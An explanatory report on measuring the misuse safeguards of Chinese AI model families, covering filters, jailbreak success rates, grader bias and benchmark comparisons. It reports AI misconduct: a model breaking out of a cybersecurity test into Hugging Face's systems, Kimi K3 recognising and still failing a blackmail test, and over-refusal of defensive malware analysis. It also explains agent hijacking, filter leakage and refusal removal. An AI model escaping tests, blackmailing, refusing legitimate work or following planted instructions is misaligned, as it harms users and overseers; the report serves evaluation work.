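# How well the misuse safeguards of Chinese AI models hold, by developer and by release

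## Chinese model families and the parts of a safeguard

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) model from helping with harmful acts, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to refuse requests for such help. Companies that run the models for customers often add filters. A user avoids those filters by downloading a model and running it on a private computer, which Chinese developers allow for most of their leading models. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and downloadable.

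The user downloads the model's weights, the parameters that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), counts a model as open-weight if anyone may download, use and modify those parameters, whether or not the developer publishes the training data, which few developers do.

### Five families and their releases

A model family is a series of models that one developer releases under one name. Five Chinese families appear repeatedly in published safety tests. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became known worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models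 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The startup Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which began at Tsinghua University, makes GLM. The startup MiniMax releases its models under its own name.

Alibaba publishes models in many sizes. Qwen3 alone comes in eight, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, so a score for "Qwen3" needs to include the model's size, because a result for the smallest may not hold for the largest. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power and mostly focus on one flagship model at a time.

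The table lists the main releases. The DeepSeek dates follow the list that DeepSeek (2026) publishes for its customers.

| Family (developer) | Release | Date | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | R1 | 20 January 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4 Preview | 24 April 2026 | Yes |
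| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August 2026 | Yes |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen | Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Yes |
| Qwen | Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | No |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | K2 | 11 July 2025 | Yes |
| Kimi | K3 | By August 2026 | Yes |
| Kimi | K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Yes, from 4 November |
| GLM (Z.ai) | GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | Yes |
| GLM | GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | Yes |
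| GLM | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Yes, from 28 August |
| MiniMax (MiniMax) | M2 | October 2025 | Yes |
| MiniMax | M2.5 | February 2026 | Yes |

Qwen4-Max is the exception because its weights stay closed, as Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) dates the model's limited preview to 11 November and its general release to 16 November. Alibaba had previously opened only one model in its top "Max" line, Qwen3.8-Max, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The company has promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models. For now, Qwen4-Max is available only on Alibaba's own services, behind whatever filters Alibaba runs there.

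Two models launched before their weights were released. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after launch, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of extra safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

The name "V4 Pro" covers two models. DeepSeek (2026) open-sourced a preview in April. The official version followed in August and, according to NVIDIA's model page, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, supersedes the preview. Safety tests from May and September 2026 therefore concern different weights, even if both are labelled "V4 Pro".

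### The path of a harmful request

If someone asks a chatbot for a program that steals passwords, the request may fail because the model never learned the relevant material, because the developer trained it to refuse, or because the company running it filters its inputs and outputs.

The first safeguard a developer can apply is to filter the training data, because a model trained on little text about attack software is less able to help an attacker. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). Alibaba says it filtered the data for Qwen4-Max for the same purpose, but the source, *Alibaba gör Qwen4-Max allmänt tillgänglig med lägre uppgiftskostnad och cyberspärrar* (Techkoll, 2026), is an AI-written news summary and therefore weak evidence.

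Such filtering is imperfect. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues point out in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that the collections are too large for any developer to find everything objectionable in them. A model may also work out the missing part from related knowledge, since much of the skill needed to exploit software flaws is the skill of finding and repairing them. Developers do not always foresee how far this goes. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking-related abilities had grown faster than expected, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A user can also supply what is missing by pasting a document into the conversation or giving the model a web search tool.

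If the model does have the knowledge, the next obstacle is the trained refusal, a reply that declines the request, usually in a sentence or two of apology. After training the model on raw text, developers train it to follow instructions, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred replies, to make it decline harmful requests. This learned tendency to refuse is the model-level safeguard.

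Refusal training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests but doesn't guarantee that it will. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The response also depends on wording, and refusal training most easily handles direct requests, which state the harmful aim plainly. A jailbreak words or frames a request so that the model gives help it would otherwise refuse. A multi-turn attack spreads the attempt over several messages in one conversation, each of which may look harmless on its own. Ablove and colleagues cite many studies in which researchers got around trained refusals, both in downloadable models and in hosted ones such as ChatGPT.

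Refusal training also leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so a successful jailbreak can yield real help, much more than it would from a model that never learned the material. This is the main argument for also filtering the training data, despite the leaks.

The remaining obstacle is the system-level safeguard, a filter or classifier that the host runs outside the model. The host is whoever runs the model for others, whether the developer or another company. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here permitted and forbidden. An input filter checks the request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's answer.

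In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues traced how such filters work at five Chinese chat services, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. They sent each service politically sensitive questions and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the server to compare what the server sent with what the user saw. Because the questions were political, the study shows how the filters work but provides little evidence of how much misuse they catch. When an input filter was triggered, the model produced nothing. Qwen's server rejected the request, while DeepSeek and Kimi sent an error message instead of an answer. These blocks were very consistent when the researchers repeated a question, but less consistent across languages. DeepSeek and Qwen blocked largely different questions in English than in Chinese.

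Output filters were far more erratic, partly because a model's answer varies from one run to the next, so a filter that looks for forbidden content will not always find it. The services also send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing, to spare the user a wait, so a filter may detect the problem only after much of the text has gone out. At DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. The browser then replaced the text with an error message, but the text had already reached the user's computer. A host could prevent this by holding back every answer until the check is complete, but this would make the service slower.

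A product that runs on the developer's own servers can also lack filters. In November 2026 DeepSeek opened the functions of its chat app to outside programmers. DeepSeek (2026) lists "model safety" as one of these functions, along with web search and voice. Programmers turn the functions on by setting a parameter, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开放“全家桶”应用API* (2026). An app that calls DeepSeek's model may run without the safety function if its programmers don't turn it on.

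### What a downloaded copy keeps

The weights are a file of numbers set by training. Leaving material out of the training data and training the model to refuse both affect those numbers, so anyone who downloads the weights gets both effects. The host's filters are separate programs that run on the host's servers and are not part of the download. The downloader would have to install a substitute, which a person intent on misuse has no reason to do.

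DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, for example, is available through several routes. DeepSeek offers it in its app and through its API. NVIDIA runs it as a trial service and published a compressed version for download in August 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy. The trained refusals should be much the same on every route, though compression may change them slightly. The filters depend entirely on who runs the model. A test through DeepSeek's app and a test of the weights alone can therefore give different results and both be accurate.

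The difference grows over time. Hall observes that a company that keeps its model's weights private can tighten the safeguards when a new risk appears. A developer that has released the weights can improve the next version but can't update the copies already in circulation.

Licences do little to change this. DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.5 use the MIT licence and Qwen3 uses the Apache 2.0 licence, both standard software licences that allow almost any modification and redistribution. Z.ai has since written its own licence for its newest model, as the download page *GLM-5.3* shows, but a licence does not stop people who are willing to break it. Users can also remove trained refusals from open weights, so tests that only prompt the unmodified model give a lower bound on the misuse it makes possible.

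### Misuse safeguards and political censorship

Chinese hosts also have a legal reason to block answers, which is easy to confuse with the first. China's rules for generative AI services require them to "uphold the core socialist values" and to produce nothing that is illegal or may harm national security. Ablove and colleagues argue that the services add filters because trained refusals are too unreliable to satisfy such rules.

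A request for instructions to make methamphetamine tests a misuse safeguard, while the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" tests political censorship. The input filters of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen all stopped the Tiananmen question when the researchers asked it in Chinese. But a model's refusal rate on political questions, meaning the share it declines to answer, is not evidence of how it handles requests about weapons or hacking. Developers teach refusals with examples, and examples about party leaders don't teach a model to refuse requests about nerve agents. Nor does a list of banned political phrases block a request for attack software. Likewise, a model that discusses Tiananmen freely may still refuse to help with a weapon.

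The censorship may come from the chat service rather than the model. Ablove and colleagues recorded one exchange in which a user interface scraper sent Qwen's chat service a question about who leads China. The model wrote a plain answer naming Xi Jinping, and the service's filter then covered it with a content warning.

### Attack success, hijacking and over-refusal

Testers usually report how often attacks work. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the tester judges that the attack worked:

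$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attempts that the tester judges successful}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) and the refusal rate don't always add up to 100%, because a tester may count only useful answers as successes. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests, and the model declines 70 and answers 30, ten of them too vaguely or wrongly to be of use. The refusal rate is 70%. The ASR is 30% if any answer counts as a success, and 20% if only useful answers count.

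Sometimes the attacker is someone other than the user. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, browsing the web or running code. Agent hijacking means planting instructions in data the agent reads, so that it acts against its user. For example, an agent sorting someone's email might open a message containing instructions to forward private documents to a stranger. Training the model to refuse harmful requests from users may not help, because the user has asked for nothing harmful. The agent has to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. The risk also depends on what the agent can do. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, whom Hall interviewed, points to the permissions an agent receives and to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit the damage.

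Over-refusal, the opposite fault, is declining a harmless request. Hall describes a case from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the malicious code for defensive purposes, but the material looked like an attack, and the commercial American models it tried first refused to examine some of it. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A model that declined every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so a low ASR is hard to interpret without knowing how the same model treats harmless requests.

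## How a robustness score is produced

An attack success rate depends on the tester as well as on the model. The tester picks the requests and the attacks, runs the model under particular settings, grades the answers and averages the grades, and any of these choices can move the result by tens of percentage points. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes one such test in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model Z.ai released in June of that year. To test how American and Chinese models handle requests for help with hacking, CAISI sent each model 30 harmful requests, each in a single message, first plainly and then with a jailbreak. It scored how often the model complied and, separately, how much relevant detail the answers contained.

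### Choosing the requests

CAISI's 30 requests cover planning an attack, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), sabotage and getting past common defences. Each states a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Much hacking work is dual-use. A company's security team may need the same code as a criminal, so refusing a request with no stated purpose could be over-refusal.

Stating a malicious purpose also makes a request easier to recognise as harmful, and a real attacker can leave the purpose out. CAISI ran a second test in which the model worked as an agent on ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits, with no openly malicious framing. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in the first test but none of the ten tasks in the second.

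Badly chosen requests can distort a robustness score. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular public set, ask for bomb-making instructions, so the average counts one topic many times. Other sets contain questions that no model could answer, or that no developer forbids. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Models had complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak, but not all of the requests were harmful. Of ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Several in the adult-content category were ordinary questions about dating apps and subscriptions, so models were marked down for answering harmless questions.

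Because CAISI keeps its requests private, developers cannot train their models on the exact wording, but outsiders also cannot check the requests for faults of this kind.

### Choosing the attacks

CAISI chose its jailbreaks from 30 that were already public, and for each model it reported the result of the most effective one. Public jailbreaks are a reasonable stand-in for what an attacker with little skill or time would use. They can also work on later models than the one they were made for. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek V3.2 worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

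A determined attacker can do better by tailoring the attack to the model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an earlier experiment that measured the difference, using an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had resisted known attacks well, with the strongest succeeding 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on another. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time. A low success rate for public attacks therefore doesn't rule out a much higher one for a skilled attacker.

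The choice of attacks also limits comparisons over time. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI used one "common jailbreaking technique", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In 2026 it used the best of 30. The change in the test may therefore explain part of any difference between an older model's score in the first report and a newer model's score in the second.

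### Running the model

A model's answers vary from run to run, so one refusal is weak evidence that it will always refuse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain requests from AdvBench to Llama 2, an older Meta model. With one try per request, none of their three graders counted a success. The researchers then collected 100 answers to each of the same requests at the default randomness setting. The grader that looked for specific, convincing help found at least one success for half of the requests. The researchers also read the answers informally themselves and put the figure at about 42%.

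The tester also has to check that the model is running properly, since a faulty installation could change which requests it refuses. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran a compressed version, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends and checked the installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's published test results, one in science and one in mathematics.

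Models may also recognise a test, and if a model refuses more often when it does, its score will overstate its safeguards. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research read 100 Kimi K3 transcripts, and in every one the model wrote explicitly that the scenario was a test. These scenarios tested for misconduct by the model itself, such as blackmail, rather than its willingness to help a criminal. But Agarwal found no simple link between recognising a test and behaving better. In one set-up, K3 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in 91% of runs and still misbehaved in roughly a quarter of them.

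### Grading compliance and detail

The crudest grader counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues show that this can greatly overstate success. They tried a translation-based attack on three models, including a small Qwen3, and graded the results in several ways. The phrase search gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model instructed to look for specific and convincing help gave 2.7%. When the researchers read a sample of 50 answers from one of the models, they found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but merely translated the request back into English.

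Souly and colleagues built their StrongREJECT grader to deal with this problem. A language model reads each answer, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the grader computes

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is entirely vague and unconvincing. An answer with a middling 3 for specificity and a full 5 for being convincing scores 0.75. To check the grader, the researchers compared it with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01.

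Much of the overstatement arises because jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. A poor answer to a jailbroken request could be a partial refusal, so Souly and colleagues ran two experiments in which refusal could not be the cause. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained its refusals away, and used the same jailbreaks on harmless exam questions given to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. An attacker who gets past the safeguard may therefore receive an answer that is incoherent, off topic or too general to use.

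CAISI scores compliance and detail separately. Its compliance score is the share of answers that a grading model judges "fully compliant". Its detail score is the percentage of keywords, from a list of relevant ones written for each question, that an answer contains. A model that answers a request for attack code by describing the general stages of an attack could score well on compliance and poorly on detail. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers to the hacking requests.

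Checking for keywords can also mislead, because a wrong answer can contain all the right terms. CAISI notes that its parallel test on sensitive biology questions covers compliance and detail but not accuracy. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, used a modified StrongREJECT grader that also rates correctness and gives the lowest rating to instructions that would almost certainly fail. Without such a check, a high detail score may overstate the danger.

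Graders also make mistakes, and they may make more of them on one model than on another. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the tester will then report

$$\text{ASR} = t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems with a true jailbreak success rate of 50%, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. The first system scores 46% if the grader recognises 76% of the successful jailbreaks and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. The second scores 60% if those figures are 90% and 30%. Testers can avoid this distortion by measuring the grader's errors separately for each model, but the researchers found that jailbreak studies rarely do so. This matters for comparisons between countries because models from different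 developers may phrase their partial refusals differently.

### Averaging, and picking the best attack

The simplest attack success rate divides successful attempts by all attempts. Many studies allow several attempts per request, however, and count the request as a success if any of them works. For $n$ requests and up to $K$ attempts at each, Nguyen and colleagues write the rate in a form equivalent to

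$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if at least one attempt at request $i$ succeeds and 0 if all of them fail. With $K = 1$ this is the simple rate again. With a larger $K$ the result can only stay the same or rise, although the model hasn't changed.

The rise can be steep. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. For 30 attempts that each succeed 10% of the time,

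$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 1 - 0.042 = 0.958$$

so a weak attack that fails nine times in ten will succeed at least once about 96% of the time.

CAISI's hacking test also involves 30 jailbreaks, but this calculation does not apply to it because CAISI scores only one of them. It picks the jailbreak that works best on the model overall and reports the share of requests on which that jailbreak succeeded. A per-request best instead counts a request as a success if any jailbreak worked on it. If every jailbreak had an independent 10% chance of working on each request, the per-request method would give about 96%, while the best single jailbreak would typically succeed on six or seven of 30 requests, or about 22%.

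Souly and colleagues found the same gap with real jailbreaks. On each of three models, the best single jailbreak had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74. Choosing the best jailbreak for each request raised the scores to between 0.95 and 0.99. The per-request figure describes an attacker who tries every jailbreak and can recognise a good answer. CAISI's figure is closer to the results of someone who looks up the jailbreak with the best reputation for a given model and uses it for every request.

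Even CAISI's milder form of selection can inflate a score. In the imaginary grid, every jailbreak had a true success rate of 10%, but the winning column reached 22% by luck. The inflation is smaller if one jailbreak really is much better than the rest. Evaluators can avoid it by choosing the attack on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. CAISI did this in its hijacking test of GLM-5.2, where it used a separate development set to choose among 31 public attacks, but it doesn't mention doing so in its description of the hacking test.

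In practice, attempts are seldom independent. In its earlier hijacking experiment, CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the second figure would have been nearly 100%. It was lower because the tasks differed widely in difficulty, and repetition helps little with a task the agent rarely carries out. The formula is best used as a warning about how much repeated attempts can matter.

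Chouldechova and colleagues show how this can mislead. One published comparison reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 answers per request to choose from and the older one had only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The researchers also took requests from another study and submitted each one to Llama 2 up to 50 times, without a jailbreak and at a high randomness setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% the other study reported for its best jailbreak, though the two studies used different graders.

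### What small samples allow

GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks, but ten tasks cannot establish that it never refuses such work. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result, and its method of calculation captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval is a standard version that works well for small samples. When an event happens zero times in $n$ tries, its lower end is zero and its upper end is

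$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For ten tries this gives 3.84 / 13.84, or about 28%. A model that refused 28% of such tasks would still have about a 4% chance of refusing none of the ten, which is low but not negligible. The ten tasks are somewhat stronger evidence than ten short questions would be, because each allowed up to 300 messages and so offered many chances to refuse. Those chances were closely related, however, so they don't count as thousands of separate tries.

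CAISI's set of 30 hacking requests narrows the range only slightly. With no successes in 30, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 11%. With 15 successes, the interval runs from about 33% to 67%, so a modest difference between two models on this test could easily be due to chance. Souly and colleagues chose 313 requests for StrongREJECT partly to reduce this uncertainty. They calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate an average score to within 0.05 with 90% confidence, even in the worst case.

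The error bars on CAISI's hijacking chart for GLM-5.2 show the standard error. For a large sample, a 95% interval extends about twice as far from the average. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage gives zero when there are no successes, so a score of 0% has no visible error bar, and readers may conclude that there is no risk. These error bars also don't account for a biased grader, poorly chosen requests or the luck involved in picking the best of 30 attacks.

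### Hosting and filters

CAISI downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them without adding filters, but it tested the closed American models over the internet with their public filters on, including any classifiers the developer had set up for particular subjects such as biology. The Chinese models' scores therefore measure only model-level safeguards, while the closed American models' scores also reflect system-level safeguards.

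CAISI says it tests Chinese models as self-hosted copies without filters, and American models behind their developers' filters, because that is how a person intent on misuse would encounter them. Self-hosting also matters outside the laboratory, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

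The objection is that CAISI compares a model alone with a model plus a filter. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates support a ranking only if they estimate comparable quantities, and these two are not comparable. If an American and a Chinese developer had trained their models to refuse equally well, the American model could still score better because its filter stopped some requests. CAISI's results are good evidence about how much harmful help the public can get from each model as released, but much weaker evidence about which developer did better at refusal training, or about what a customer of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service would see. CAISI did not test those services, and it cautions that they might give different results, especially on safeguards.

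Testing the American models without their filters would separate the two effects, and it is technically possible. CAISI switched these filters off to measure the models' full capabilities, and UK AISI and CAISI did the same in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A table of hacking ability and a chart of refusals may therefore show the same American model in two different configurations, which makes the reports easy to misread.

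Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 gives some idea of how much a filter can change refusal rates. Agarwal worked alone and published the logs. He ran K3 once through Moonshot's own service, with its filter active, and once on the official weights at another host, Together, without a filter. On Moonshot's service, K3 appeared to refuse 98% of unsafe requests and 70% of harmless ones. Without the filter, the figures were 86.5% and 4%. The unfiltered results suggest that the model itself tells harmful and harmless requests apart fairly well, though the filtered results alone would make its refusals look almost indiscriminate.

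Agarwal attributes the difference in over-refusal to the filter because most of the harmless requests that failed on Moonshot's service returned an empty answer instead of a written refusal. Among harmless questions from a test of biological knowledge, 93% came back empty. The filter also reduced the share of unsafe requests that got through from 13.5% to 2%, a benefit that was not trivial but was much smaller than the increase in over-refusal.

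K3's step-by-step reasoning was on at Moonshot and off at Together, which may account for some of the change. An empty answer can also mean that a model used up its allotted length before it began to reply. In addition, the refusal figures in the audit's appendix do not match those in its main text. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but a 66-point gap on harmless requests, most of them with empty replies, is hard to explain without a filter.

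## Chinese families compared on the same tests

A shared test uses the same requests, attacks and grader for every model, so it is better evidence of a difference between families than separate reports are. None of the shared tests described here covers all five families in depth, and most of the detail comes from two of them.

Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, tested 22 Chinese and Western models. Most of the team works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. For general misuse, they took requests from public sets such as AdvBench and sorted them into six categories, including privacy, illegal activity and physical harm. The published percentages imply 50 requests per category, or 300 in all. Each model received every request plainly and then inside each of five public role-play jailbreaks, for 1,500 jailbroken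 attempts per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers. The ASR is an average over all five jailbreaks, whereas CAISI reports only its most successful jailbreak.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Chinese-language test called C-SafeQA. Most of the researchers work for Anhui SparkShield, a company linked to the Chinese AI firm iFLYTEK. They took 269 specific risks from an internal safety policy and wrote each as a question and as a statement, giving 538 plain prompts. They then used 21 kinds of disguise to produce another 8,877. Four models each answered all 9,415 prompts once. The researchers ran the models' full weights themselves, with outside filters and step-by-step reasoning switched off.

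Three models, from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, graded each answer as safe, unsafe or disputed, and a fourth reviewed the answers they disagreed on. Human experts then checked a fifth of the unanimous grades and up to four fifths of the most contested ones. The unsafe rates exclude disputed answers, which made up about 1% of the total.

### Plain requests barely separate the families

Almost every Chinese model refuses a harmful request that states its aim openly. Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max each failed on 0.3% of the plain requests from Tong and colleagues, or one answer in 300. GLM-4.7 failed on 3.0%, or nine answers. These counts are so small that the 95% intervals overlap slightly. One failure in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%, and nine failures with a rate as low as 1.6%.

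The plain prompts in C-SafeQA gave similar results. Qwen3.5 answered 0.9% of them unsafely, MiniMax M2.5 1.1%, Kimi K2.5 1.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 3.4%.

DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale, a variant tuned for long reasoning, was an outlier. It failed on 11.7% of the plain requests, against 0.3% for the ordinary V3.2. Tong and colleagues suggest that specialising a model for reasoning uses up capacity that safety training needs. Their results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that DeepSeek gave this variant less refusal training.

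Failure rates were much higher on plain science questions, where all 13 models tested, including Anthropic's Claude models, failed on between 23% and 29% of them. Tong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary scientific query can get past a model's safeguards. Since developers with very different safety records got nearly the same score, the questions or the grader may account for much of the failure rate.

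### Role-play jailbreaks separate them, but the subject changes the order

The table gives the failure rates, in percent, that Tong and colleagues measured. It includes Doubao, the model family of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They did not test MiniMax. The last column covers scenarios about help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Model | General misuse, plain | General misuse, jailbroken | Science, jailbroken | Industry, jailbroken | Mass-harm scenarios |
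|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 37.2 | 12.7 | 79.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 21.8 | 13.4 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | 11.7 | 45.3 | 55.3 | 39.0 | 90.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | – | 3.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.7 | 4.7 | 20.9 | 4.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.7 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.3 | 11.1 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
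| Doubao 1.6 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 34.6 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 | – | 6.4 | 51.5 |

On general misuse, the jailbreaks raised the failure rate of Kimi K2 from 1.3% to 18.0% and that of DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.3% to 9.6%, while Kimi K2.5's rate barely changed. Attacks succeeded 144 times against DeepSeek V3.2 and 132 times against Qwen3-235B, a difference too small to rank the two models.

GLM-4.7 did slightly better with the jailbreaks than without them. These role-play scripts have circulated for years, so developers have had time to train against them. A familiar script may therefore make a request easier to recognise as harmful. If so, the low score may not carry over to new jailbreaks.

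An average over five jailbreaks can also hide a serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one that works. Kimi K2's 18.0% corresponds to 270 successes in 1,500 attempts. If all 270 came from a single jailbreak, that jailbreak worked in 90% of its 300 attempts.

The families rank differently depending on the subject tested, even within this one study. Qwen3-Max resisted the general jailbreaks less well than Doubao, GLM-4.7 or Kimi K2.5, but it had by far the lowest failure rate on the mass-harm scenarios. GLM-4.7's failure rate was 2.4% on jailbroken general requests and 80.0% on mass harm. A low failure rate on general requests therefore does not show that a model's safeguards will hold on weapons, where failure would matter most.

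GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe, not whether its instructions would work, so DeepSeek V3.2's 94.4% does not measure how often it produced a usable weapon design.

Filtering by its host may also partly explain Qwen3-Max's 5.6%. Alibaba never released that model's weights, so the testers had to reach it over the internet, where a filter for weapons topics could have blocked their requests. Tong and colleagues do not mention hosts or filters when they describe their set-up.

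### Disguised questions in Chinese

C-SafeQA shows a different pattern, partly because its 21 disguises go well beyond role-play. Some change the format or language of the request, and others hide the harmful content in the text so that the model has to reconstruct it. The methods that hide content worked best by far. Averaged over the four models, five of them drew unsafe answers between 35% and 91% of the time.

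The table shows Yang and colleagues' results in percent. "Practical help" is the share of answers that were both unsafe and of medium or high practical use.

| Model | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, disguised | Unsafe, all | Practical help | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 4.2 | 53.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.1 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 5.9 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.4 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
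| Kimi K2.5 | 1.9 | 30.1 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 31.7 |

Kimi K2.5 handled plain prompts better than DeepSeek V3.2 but handled disguised prompts worse. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 largely resisted the role-play attacks but were weak against concealed text.

Each model gave more than 9,000 answers, so chance in individual answers has little effect on these rates. But all the prompts derive from the same 269 risks, so the test is narrower than its size suggests. The broad policy behind it covers vulgar and "unethical" content, cults and risks to minors as well as crime and violence. In one example, a model's accurate translation of a French sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures counted as unsafe because it repeated the message without a warning.

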